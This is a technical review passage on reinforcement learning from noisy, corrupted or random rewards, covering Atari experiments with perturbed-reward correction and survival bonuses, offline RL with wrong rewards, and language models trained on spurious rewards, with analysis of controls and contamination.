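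The researchers shrank every screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels, so that they could count how often each image and each transition occurred. From these counts they calculated:

- **Input entropy**, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of time an agent spent on each image. It is high when the agent sees many images about equally often.
- **Information gain**, which measures how much the recorded transitions reveal about what follows each image and action.
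- **Empowerment**, which measures how much the next image reveals about the action the agent took. It is zero if actions have no visible effect.

They also measured similarity to human play as the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. The table gives the correlations across three Atari games and Minecraft, followed by the correlation with score within each game.

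| Measure | Score, all games | Human similarity, all games | Score, Breakout | Score, Seaquest | Score, Montezuma's Revenge | Score, Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

All three measures correlate more strongly with human similarity than with score. Score correlates with human similarity at 0.67, lower than input entropy or information gain. In Seaquest, the agent trained only on the score shared fewer images with human players than random play did, despite scoring much higher. Apparently an agent can score well without seeing much of what a human player sees, and can also see much of it without scoring well.

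The evidence is limited, however. The combined figures come from 26 agent-game pairs, and the correlations within single games, based on five or seven agents each, are not statistically significant. The agent that does nothing scores lowest on almost every measure, which raises all the correlations. The similarity to human play is also only relative, since even in Breakout no agent shared more than 3.5% of its images with the human players.

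Some results depend on how the researchers calculated them. When they counted every repetition of a transition instead of only the first, the correlation between information gain and score changed from 0.49 to −0.44. When they used another measure of human similarity, its correlation with score fell from 0.67 to 0.26, though its correlation with input entropy stayed high at 0.77.

### Beyond Atari

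Reward-free agents have done much worse in some newer environments. DM-HARD-8 is a set of eight tasks in a 3D world, where the agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple, the only source of reward. The objects and their positions change between episodes. BYOL-Explore did well on five of the tasks when it trained on both curiosity and the task reward. Guo and colleagues report that it earned some reward on only two when it trained on curiosity alone. Exploring new places leads to the apple only if the agent also happens to complete the steps in between.

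In the Minecraft task that Matusch and colleagues used, the agent earns reward by chopping wood. RND trained without this reward earned 0.0013 per step, compared with 0.0012 for random play. But the agent trained on the task reward also earned 0.0012, so 12 million frames were too few for either to learn much. The result therefore can't show whether an agent can learn to play well without the task reward.

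Some recent work has returned to much simpler settings than Atari. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) describes an agent that learns to spread its time evenly over all the states it can reach. In small navigation tasks with sparse rewards, the agent explored more of the environment than standard reward-free methods did, and its pretraining was a useful starting point for later training on the reward. The method has yet to be extended to complex inputs such as game screens.

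## What noisy-reward experiments on Atari measure

The scores that agents reach without game reward are a baseline for experiments in which the agent receives an unreliable reward. If an agent trained on an unreliable score plays no better than one trained on curiosity or survival, it probably learned nothing from the score. Wang, Liu and Li ran such an experiment on seven Atari games in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018; final version at AAAI 2020). They replaced rewards at random, measured how well PPO learned from the noisy rewards, and tested a correction for the noise.

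### The confusion matrix and the corrected reward

In this noise model, a true reward of level j reaches the agent as level k with a fixed probability. These probabilities form the confusion matrix C, with one row for each true level. With two levels, two error rates describe C: e₊ is the chance that the higher reward appears as the lower one, and e₋ is the chance of the opposite error. If both are 0.2, the rows of C are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The noise depends only on the true reward, so the error rates are the same on every screen and for every action.

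The correction replaces each observed reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that its average equals the true reward. Suppose the levels are 0 and 1 and both error rates equal e. Let a be the surrogate for an observed 0 and b the surrogate for an observed 1. They have to satisfy two equations, one for each true reward:

(1 − e)a + eb = 0

ea + (1 − e)b = 1

The solution is a = −e/(1 − 2e) and b = (1 − e)/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.1, the agent receives −0.125 in place of an observed 0 and 1.125 in place of an observed 1. When the true reward is 0, the agent therefore receives 0.9 × (−0.125) + 0.1 × 1.125 = 0 on average. For more than two levels, the surrogate values are C⁻¹R, where R is the list of true levels.

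Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, the method underlying DQN, still finds the best policy with surrogate rewards when the number of states and actions is finite. It needs more experience because the surrogates vary more than the true rewards, and their upper bound on that experience grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². With two reward levels, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the factor is about 1.6 when both error rates are 10% and 6.25 when both are 30%. When both are 50%, C has no inverse because the observed reward no longer depends on the true one. Above 50% the problem gets easier again, because an agent that knows its rewards are usually wrong can reverse them.

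The agent needs to know the matrix C to correct for the noise. In small control tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated C by collecting the rewards observed for each combination of state and action, treating the most common one as true, and counting how often the others appeared. Atari has too many possible screens for this method, so they gave the true C to the Atari agents that used the correction.

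### Scores on five Atari games

The seven games were Air Raid, Alien, Carnival, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Pong and Seaquest. The agents trained on clipped rewards for 50 million steps (30 million in Pong), and each score is an average over three training runs. The paper lists scores for five games and shows learning curves for all seven.

The table below covers the runs with symmetric noise, where both error rates are equal. The example commands in the paper's code repository, *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, call this noise type "anti_iden", after the anti-identity matrix, which reverses the order of the reward levels. If the levels are 0 and 1, it swaps them. Each cell gives the score without correction, then the score with it. The random-play scores are the usual reference values, which Aitchison and colleagues list.

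| Game | Random play | 10% noise | 30% noise | 70% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 1,815 / 1,741 | 543 / 1,638 | 485 / 1,799 | 541 / 1,901 |
| Carnival | no reference | 1,239 / 3,630 | 920 / 966 | 380 / 1,045 | 6 / 4,262 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 1,709 / 2,547 | 1,110 / 1,470 | 492 / 1,448 | 535 / 2,515 |
| Phoenix | 761 | 4,609 / 7,586 | 2,600 / 4,172 | 127 / 4,970 | 1,411 / 6,759 |
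| Seaquest | 68 | 849 / 1,611 | 728 / 409 | 0 / 493 | 451 / 1,707 |

Two of the Seaquest figures are uncertain. The paper prints 588.8 for the uncorrected agent at 90% noise, which is also the printed average for all five games. That average implies a Seaquest score of about 451, so 588.8 is probably a copying mistake. At 30% noise, the 2020 version of the paper gives 409 as the uncorrected score, so one version seems to have swapped the two numbers. (It also changes the first three uncorrected Alien scores slightly, to 1,835, 538 and 495.)

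Wang and colleagues report that the correction raised the average score by 67.5% at 10% noise and by 46.7% at 30%. These are averages of raw points, so games with large scores dominate them. At 10% noise, Phoenix and Carnival account for 78% of the improvement, while the corrected agent did slightly worse in Alien.

Measuring tolerance of noise would require comparing the noisy agents with agents trained on the true reward. The repository includes a script for training such agents, but the paper shows their results only for Pong. The nearest substitute is the corrected agent at 10% noise, whose reward is right on average and not much more variable than the true one. Compared with that agent, the uncorrected agent at 10% noise scored no lower in Alien, about a third lower in Ms. Pac-Man, and two thirds lower in Carnival.

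The corrected scores also show roughly how much luck affects the results. At 90% noise, the surrogate for an observed 0 is 1.125 and the surrogate for an observed 1 is −0.125, the reverse of the values at 10%. The observed rewards are reversed too, so the agent gets the same mixture of surrogate rewards at both noise levels. The corrected runs at 10% and 90% are therefore repeats of the same experiment, and their scores differ by between 1% and 17%. The same holds for 30% and 70%, where the differences reach 20%. If 728 were the corrected Seaquest score at 30%, as the 2020 version implies, the Seaquest scores at 30% and 70% would differ by 48%, so the 2018 order looks more likely.

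### How flipped zeros reward survival

In most Atari games, the true reward is 0 on nearly every step. Flipping zeros and ones at random therefore creates many more false points than it removes real ones. If the true reward is 0, the agent receives 1 with probability e. If it is 1, the agent receives 1 with probability 1 − e. Both cases fit one formula for the average reward:

average observed reward = e + (1 − 2e)r

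The first term is a constant survival bonus that the agent collects on every step it stays alive. The second is the true reward on a reduced scale. An agent that never dies collects a discounted total of e/(1 − γ) from the bonus alone. The table compares this total, for γ = 0.99, with the value of scoring once.

| Noise | Average observed reward | Value of the bonus if the agent never dies | Effect of scoring once |
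|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 + 0.8r | 10 | gains 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.3 + 0.4r | 30 | gains 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.7 − 0.4r | 70 | loses 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.8r | 90 | loses 0.8 |

At 10% noise, staying alive is worth as much as scoring 12.5 times at once, and at 30% it is worth as much as scoring 75 times. Above 50%, scoring lowers the agent's reward, but surviving longer still increases its total reward because even the steps on which it scores have a positive average reward.

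The survival bonus can outweigh the score. In Matusch and colleagues' data, a Seaquest agent trained on the score earned 0.76 points per step. Every hit in Seaquest is worth at least 20 points, so that agent scored at most about once every 26 steps. With 10% noise, its hits would add about 0.03 to the average reward per step, while the survival bonus would add 0.1.

Wang and colleagues do not discuss a survival bonus, and whether their agents received one depends on two details of the set-up. The first is the number of reward levels. The main text describes rewards clipped to −1, 0 and 1, while the appendix specifies rewards of 0 and 1 for every game except Pong. With three levels, the anti-identity matrix would leave rewards of 0 unchanged, so there would be no bonus. The scores suggest that there were two levels, because with three the correction at 10% noise would only multiply each reward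 by 1.25, which is unlikely to have tripled the Carnival score.

The second detail is whether losing a life ended the training episode. If only the end of the game ends the episode, an agent loses much less of the bonus when it loses an early life. Wang and colleagues took their preprocessing from DQN, so their training episodes probably ended at every lost life.

### Removing the bonus

With two levels, the surrogate reward has a simpler form:

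surrogate = (observed reward − e) / (1 − 2e)

The correction subtracts the survival bonus and rescales the rest. When the noise is below 50%, the rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so the best policy stays the same. The corrected and uncorrected agents also faced equally random flips. Comparing them at 10% and 30% noise therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the survival bonus.

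In that experiment, the bonus mostly lowered scores. At 10% noise, agents with it scored 33% less in Ms. Pac-Man, 39% less in Phoenix, 47% less in Seaquest and 66% less in Carnival than agents without it. In Alien, the bonus made no clear difference at 10% noise, but agents with it scored two thirds less at 30%. It may have helped only in Seaquest at 30% noise, where the two versions of the paper print the scores with and without the bonus in opposite orders.

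A survival bonus can do this in Carnival, a shooting gallery where the game ends when the player runs out of bullets. An agent rewarded for every step has a reason to save its bullets, and the uncorrected agent at 90% noise, which also lost reward for each hit, scored only 6 points. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, an agent can probably survive longer by avoiding its pursuers than by going after the points near them.

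The bonus may also make learning harder without changing what the agent prefers. PPO trains a network to estimate the value of each screen. At 30% noise, the bonus raises those values by as much as 30, while scoring raises them by 0.4, so a small relative error in the estimate can hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish this effect from a real preference for safety.

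None of these five games resembles Breakout, where the same bonus would probably help.

### When scoring costs reward

The uncorrected runs at 70% and 90% noise happen to be useful controls. Scoring reduced the agents' reward on average, so they could not have learned to score from the reward. Any points they made came from random movement or staying alive.

In Alien, these agents scored 485 and 541 points, more than twice the score of random play. The player collects points by moving through a maze, so an agent that learns to avoid the aliens will pick up some points even if it isn't trained to collect them. The curiosity-driven agent that Gao and colleagues trained without game reward scored almost the same, 492. Agents of this kind therefore seem to get about 500 points in Alien without any useful information about the score.

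The uncorrected agent at 30% noise scored 543, no better than the agents that lost reward for scoring. By that comparison, it learned nothing from the score, although a comparison with random play alone would suggest that it learned a good deal from a badly corrupted reward. At 10% noise, the agent scored 1,815, more than three times as much as any of these controls, so it clearly did learn from the noisy score.

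Agents tolerated more noise in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent at 30% noise scored 1,110 points, while the two agents that lost reward for scoring made 492 and 535. The reward still helped at 30% noise, even though the survival bonus was 75 times as large as the gain from scoring once.

In Seaquest, the agent at 10% noise scored 849 points. The control at 90% noise scored about 451, the curious agent scored 472, and repeating one action almost all the time scored 451 in the original benchmark. The noisy reward therefore seems to have added about 400 points to what an agent can get without it. The score with correction was 1,611, so uncorrected noise removed most of the reward's benefit, although 849 is still more than 12 times the score from random play.

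Some results don't fit the survival explanation. At 70% noise, the Seaquest agent scored exactly 0, so it must have learned to avoid scoring. At 90%, where the penalty for scoring is twice as large, it scored about 451. Phoenix shows the same pattern, with 127 points at 70% and 1,411 at 90%, compared with 761 for random play. Learning less at 70%, where the rewards are more random, would not by itself explain scores below random play, because an agent that had learned nothing would play at random. Each score comes from three runs, so chance could be part of the explanation.

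The runs with unequal error rates are even harder to explain. In one set, 10% of zeros became ones and 30% of ones became zeros, for an average reward of 0.1 + 0.6r. The bonus is smaller and the signal stronger than with 30% symmetric noise, so the agents should have done better. In Phoenix, they scored 251 points, compared with 2,600 under symmetric noise. Correction raised this only to 644, still below random play. Swapping the two error rates would not explain the result, because the signal would still be stronger than with symmetric noise. Either the agents received different noise from what the table's labels describe, or something besides the average reward had a large effect.

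An error rate of 50% would have been a better control than 70% or 90%. At 50%, the average reward would be 0.5 on every step whatever the agent did, so it could raise its return only by surviving longer. The paper's tables have no results between 30% and 70%.

The scores are also low by human standards. At 10% noise, the uncorrected agents reached human-normalised scores of 2% in Seaquest, 21% in Ms. Pac-Man, 23% in Alien and 59% in Phoenix.

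### Pong, where no bonus arises

Pong has three reward levels: −1 when the agent misses the ball, 1 when the opponent does, and 0 otherwise. Symmetric noise swaps 1 and −1 with probability e and leaves 0 unchanged, so the average observed reward is (1 − 2e)r, where r is the true reward. When e is above 50%, the agent receives more reward on average for losing a point than for winning one.

Wang and colleagues report that correcting for reward noise helps PPO reach the best policy in Pong. Winning at Pong is better evidence than a high score in most other games that an agent learned from its reward, because agents that did not learn from the game's reward have lost. The best trivial policy in the original benchmark lost by 20.8 points, and the curious agent of Gao and colleagues lost by 9.1.

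However, Pong's rewards contain much less noise than the percentages suggest. A game that ends 21–20 has 41 steps with a non-zero reward, and 10% noise would flip about four of them. In a game with rewards of 0 and 1, such as Seaquest, the same 10% applies to every step, so 1,000 steps without a hit would produce about 100 false points. Tolerating 10% noise is therefore considerably easier in Pong than in Seaquest.

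### CartPole, where the reward is all bonus

In CartPole, by contrast, the agent receives 1 on every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed, so the true reward is only a survival bonus. If noise changes a fraction e of these rewards to −1, the average reward per step is 1 − 2e. This is positive when e is below 50%, so an agent should learn to balance the pole, and negative when e is above 50%, so it should learn to drop it.

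Wang and colleagues tested five algorithms. Four learn action values, and the fifth, the cross-entropy method (CEM), tries batches of policies and keeps the most successful. The table gives the average number of steps the pole stayed up. In the row for averaged rewards, the agent received the mean of the noisy rewards it had observed in similar situations.

| Reward | Mean reward | Q-learning | CEM | Sarsa | DQN | Dueling DQN |
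|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% noise | 0.8 | 170 | 98 | 165 | 187 | 188 |
| 30% noise | 0.4 | 135 | 29 | 144 | 173 | 169 |
| 70% noise | −0.4 | 57 | 19 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| 70% noise, averaged | −0.4 | 71 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| 70% noise, corrected | 1 | 172 | 83 | 174 | 189 | 191 |

Four of the five algorithms kept the pole up for most of the 200 steps at 30% noise and collapsed at 70%. Averaging removes much of the randomness but leaves the mean negative, and it hardly helped. Correction makes the mean positive again, and the scores recovered. What ruined these agents at 70% was the sign of the reward, and the randomness did comparatively little. (CEM, which had already collapsed at 30%, is the exception.)

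The four algorithms' good scores at 30% noise are weak evidence that they tolerate noise. The noise reduced the survival bonus from 1 to 0.4, and any positive bonus leads to the same best policy.

The correction at 70% also needs more information than the noisy rewards contain. In every state, the most common observed reward is −1, so a majority vote would pick −1 as the true reward. Rewards that are always 1 and flipped 70% of the time look exactly like rewards that are always −1 and flipped 30% of the time. The successful estimate must therefore depend on another assumption, such as that −1 is never a true reward.

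Pendulum, the other control task in the study, has episodes of fixed length, so a survival bonus can have no effect. The noise moved rewards between 17 levels. At 70% noise, an agent averaged −8.8 per step without correction and −1.1 with it, where 0 is perfect. At 10% and 30% noise, the same algorithm averaged −1.0 and −1.2 without correction, so it tolerated moderate noise without help from a survival bonus.

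### An inaccurate learned reward in Seaquest

A reward can also be unreliable because a network has learned it badly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward from the last four frames of Breakout or Seaquest, using the true rewards from an expert's games. They then blurred one part of the screen at a time to see which parts affected the prediction.

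The prediction depended mostly on the ball in Breakout and mostly on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes on the same step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout's display changes one step later, too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

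They then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or the learned one, with and without the display. Every reward network had been trained with the display visible.

| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, display shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, display removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, display shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
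| Seaquest, display removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The agent trained on the noisiest reward, in Seaquest without the display, achieved the largest share of the score reached with the true reward. Michaud and colleagues call the two scores "somewhat comparable" and conclude that a reward can be far off numerically and still train a better-than-random policy.

The experiments did not include an agent trained without reward, and adding one changes the comparison. In Seaquest, the 540 points are not far above the curious agent's 472 or the 451 from a nearly fixed action. Most of the apparent 58% could therefore be unrelated to the learned reward. In Breakout, both agents with a learned reward scored less than the curious agent's 264 points, although the curious agent had trained about five times as long.

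A learned reward can also contain an accidental survival bonus. The network's output on a step without points is rarely exactly 0. If it averaged just 0.05, staying alive forever would be worth 5 at γ = 0.99, as much as scoring five times at once. An average of −0.05 would encourage the agent to die. It is unclear which of these happened in Seaquest, but either would affect the agent's score without giving it any information about how to earn points.

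The same paper contains a simpler example, in which an agent moves through a grid towards a goal square. An agent standing on the goal hides it from view, so the reward network learned to output 0 when a goal was visible and 1 when none was. In a new grid with two goals, at least one was always visible, and the network's output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on the network's output did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because a small penalty for every step spent off a goal is enough to send an agent there.

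### Later correction methods

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, point out two limits of the surrogate reward. It requires a small set of possible reward values, and because it estimates the confusion matrix separately, it cannot use the fact that similar situations usually have similar rewards. Their own method works as follows:

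1. It divides the range of possible rewards into intervals.
2. A network takes the current state, the action and the next state, and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall into each interval. Its training penalises a miss more heavily the further off it is.
3. The method treats the most likely interval as the true one and moves the observed reward there before the agent learns from it.

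A more general version trains several such networks, each with a different number of intervals, and uses their prediction errors to choose between them. At least one of the two versions came within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 test settings, while the strongest competing method did so in 11.

This method should remove the survival bonus from rewards of 0 and 1 with less than 50% noise, without using the error rate. On a step without points, 0 would still be the most common observation, so the network would restore the reward to 0. Above 50% noise, the wrong reward is the most common observation, and the method would consistently produce it.

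Chen and colleagues also discuss an earlier method, which replaces each reward with a prediction of its average. They write that it is suitable only for noise that leaves the best policy unchanged, such as noise that changes a reward r to ω₀r + ω₁ on average, with ω₀ positive. Flipping zeros and ones at a rate e below 50% has this effect, with ω₀ = 1 − 2e and ω₁ = e. But the best policy stays the same only if the agent cannot affect how long an episode lasts. In a game where it can die, the constant ω₁ is a survival bonus and may change which policy is best. A method that predicts the average accurately would reproduce the bonus along with the score, as the averaged rewards did in CartPole.

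*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses the surrogate reward to train AI systems that operate computers. A second model judges from the screen whether the agent has completed its task. The method treats this verdict as a noisy reward of 0 or 1, corrects it for the judge's error rates, and passes it to PPO. If the judge gives one verdict per attempt, its false positives add the same average amount to each attempt's reward, regardless of the attempt's length. The agent would then gain almost nothing by prolonging an attempt, unlike an Atari agent that can collect false points on every step.

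### Recent robustness tests on Atari

Tests of corrupted rewards on Atari seem to have become rare, and recent robustness studies more often corrupt the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds two idle actions to each of six games and shows the agent a random photograph whenever it takes one of those actions. The paper's own exploration method lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up 'n Down, and gained 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored best in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score with them. Since the game's reward is unchanged, these results measure whether an agent can resist a distracting picture, and are little evidence of whether it could learn from a false score.

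*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports tests on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner in which an attacker slightly changes each pixel to mislead a trained DQN agent. Against one type of attack, the paper's method scored 60% higher in Freeway than the alternatives. A control would be useful here too, because an agent that only holds the joystick up in Freeway scores about 21 points however the attacker changes the screen.

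## Training on deliberately wrong rewards outside Atari

Most studies of noisy Atari rewards lack a control trained without a useful reward, but researchers in two other fields have run such controls. One team trained agents on recordings of simulated robots after replacing the recorded rewards, and another rewarded language models at random for their answers to math problems. Many of these agents and models still did well.

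### Offline learning from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. Each record contains a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) changed only the rewards, replacing them in three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1.

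One task was hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards with an algorithm called ATAC often did much better than both the policy that had produced the data and behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. On some datasets they beat the agent trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards gave them credit for doing so.

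The full study covered five algorithms, 15 datasets from a benchmark called D4RL and 15 robot-arm tasks from another called Meta-World, and required about 16,000 trained agents. The D4RL datasets come from three simulated robots: hopper, the two-legged walker2d, and halfcheetah, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. For each robot there are five datasets, which differ in how well the recorded policies performed. The results depended heavily on the dataset:

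| Datasets | What the recordings contain | Results with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random, hopper-medium, walker2d-medium | Mediocre or poor play, in which longer episodes score higher | ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, generally did well |
| Walker2d-expert, halfcheetah-expert | Almost only good play | All five algorithms could reach expert level |
| Hopper-expert | Almost only good play | Three algorithms did well, two scored lower |
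| Hopper and walker2d, medium-replay | Play by many policies of different quality | Generally worse than with the true reward |
| Halfcheetah, other than expert | Play of varying quality, in episodes of equal length | In most cases no better than the recorded play or a copy of it |

The clearest failure was on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where the recorded episodes score from 0 to nearly 100. The agents' scores fell as the reward became less like the true one.

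The results also depended on the algorithm. CQL did badly with wrong rewards on the walker2d data. The paper says it failed almost completely on all the walker2d datasets, but also lists it among the algorithms that reached expert level on one of them. The decision transformer, which learns to imitate recordings with a given total reward and does not explicitly maximise reward, was mostly insensitive to the wrong rewards.

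### Pessimism and biased data

An offline agent cannot check its estimate for an action that is missing from its data. If the estimate is too high, the agent will choose the action and may fail. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means they assign low values to anything the data do not cover well.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid world with a key worth 1 point and lava worth −1. A recording ends early if the agent touches the lava and otherwise continues to a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. For each action in a given square, the learning algorithm subtracts a penalty from the action's value. The penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that square, so an action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of one recorded once. The algorithm also assumes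 the worst possible outcome after a short recording ends.

The pessimistic agent reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while the behaviour-cloning agent did not. Pessimism made the agent prefer routes it could follow for a long time without leaving the data, and the recordings that ended at the key were the longest. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct and the pattern in the recordings a length bias.

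The survival instinct leads a pessimistic agent to keep its whole future path within the data. Behaviour cloning lacks this instinct, because an agent that copies recorded actions can still reach states that the data doesn't cover. The pessimistic agent in effect maximises the wrong reward among policies that stay within the data. If all of those policies are good, it hardly matters which one the agent learns.

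Their main theorem makes this precise. Informally, it has three conditions:

1. The data cover every situation and action that the best policy would encounter.
2. The algorithm is sufficiently pessimistic.
3. The data are positively biased, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on one of the wrong rewards is also close to the best policy on the true reward.

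The learned policy then comes close to the best possible true return and rarely leaves the data, whichever of the wrong rewards the agent trained on. The shortfall in return and the chance of leaving the data both shrink towards zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under every reward that agrees with the data. One such reward heavily penalizes leaving the data, so the algorithm must avoid leaving.

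The theorem explains the good results on expert data, where an agent can stay within the recordings only by acting like the expert. It also explains the medium-replay results. Those datasets come from many policies, so an agent can stay within them in many ways, some of them bad, and it needs the true reward to choose among them. More varied data can therefore make an agent less tolerant of a bad reward, even though researchers usually prefer varied data.

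Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from the hopper and walker2d data when they used wrong rewards, so the agents' caution came from pessimism rather than from an end-of-episode signal. If those transitions had remained, the random rewards, which average 0.5, would have acted as a bonus for staying upright, and the negated rewards would probably have encouraged the robot to fall.

Each Meta-World dataset contained ten demonstrations by a scripted expert and 100 by the same script with random disturbances. The random and negated rewards were never negative, and failed attempts lasted 500 steps while successful ones ended early, so failures usually collected more reward. The pessimistic algorithms ATAC and PSPI nevertheless matched or beat behaviour cloning in most tasks, on goals that were not in the data. However, cloning was often better than offline learning with the true reward,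 so much of the skill could be learned by copying.

### Scoring a dataset under wrong rewards

Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias of a dataset by training on it with all three wrong rewards:

estimated bias = J\* / max(J\* − min(J₀, Jᵣ, Jₙ), 0)

Here J\* is an estimate of the best possible score, and J₀, Jᵣ and Jₙ are the true scores of agents trained on zero, random and negated rewards. Suppose J\* is 100. If the worst of the three agents scores 80, the estimated bias is 100/20 = 5. If it scores 50, the bias is 2, and if it scores 0, the bias is 1. If it scores 100, the denominator is zero and the bias is infinite. ATAC had an infinite bias on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

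The score depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. A low score can mean that the data contain much bad behaviour, or that the algorithm is not pessimistic enough to stay within the data. The score also omits the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, so a task that an algorithm cannot learn from any reward looks the same as one where only the wrong rewards fail. Li and colleagues recommend training with both true and wrong rewards when comparing algorithms. Otherwise, an algorithm could do well on a benchmark just by staying close to good data.

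### Random rewards for language models

Language models that solve mathematics problems often train by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a solution, and a program gives it 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this check with less informative ones. Its main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had trained on large amounts of mathematical text before any reinforcement learning.

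They used an algorithm called GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of a response, which determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to produce it, is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The table gives the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a point | Gain, percentage points | Share of the true-reward gain |
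|---|---|---|---|
| True | A correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect | An answer that matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 47% |

Without a control, a 21.4-point gain could be mistaken for strong evidence that the reward had taught the model mathematics. Random rewards helped other model families much less. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models gained substantially only from the true reward, and Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards.

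The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from the true reward and 10.2 from random rewards. On the 2025 edition, whose problems appeared after the model's training data had been collected, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Behaviour the model already had

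Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on random rewards, it used code in 95.6% of its solutions. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the increase in code use would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, accounting for nearly half the gain from random rewards.

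The researchers tested this explanation by making the model begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same statement lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the benefit depended on a skill that only some models had.

Code was not the only cause of the gains. When the researchers combined the format reward with a ban on Python, the gain disappeared, as expected, but the incorrect reward still produced a gain on MATH-500 under the same ban. They suggest that training may also have encouraged other useful habits, such as repeating less text.

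Some of the gain may have come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results and standardised tests, and found that most were considerably too low. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original under a proper evaluation. Training may have taught the models mainly to use the test's answer format. In support of this concern, the follow-up paper *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

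### Test questions seen in training

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, neither model could complete any, and Qwen's accuracy on the partial questions fell to 2%.

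Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten calculation steps. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, made no reliable progress with random ones and quickly got worse with inverted ones. They conclude that memorised problems, rather than general mathematical ability, explain the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same idea, hypothesising that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

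The memorisation test is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Many have answers with long decimals, and the model's accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. Random rewards may have failed on these problems because the model was already weak at them.

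### Bias in the training algorithm

None of this explains why random rewards change a model in any consistent direction. A random reward is as likely to go to a good solution as to a bad one, so the average advantage of every response is zero. An algorithm that exactly followed the reward's average effect would leave performance unchanged.

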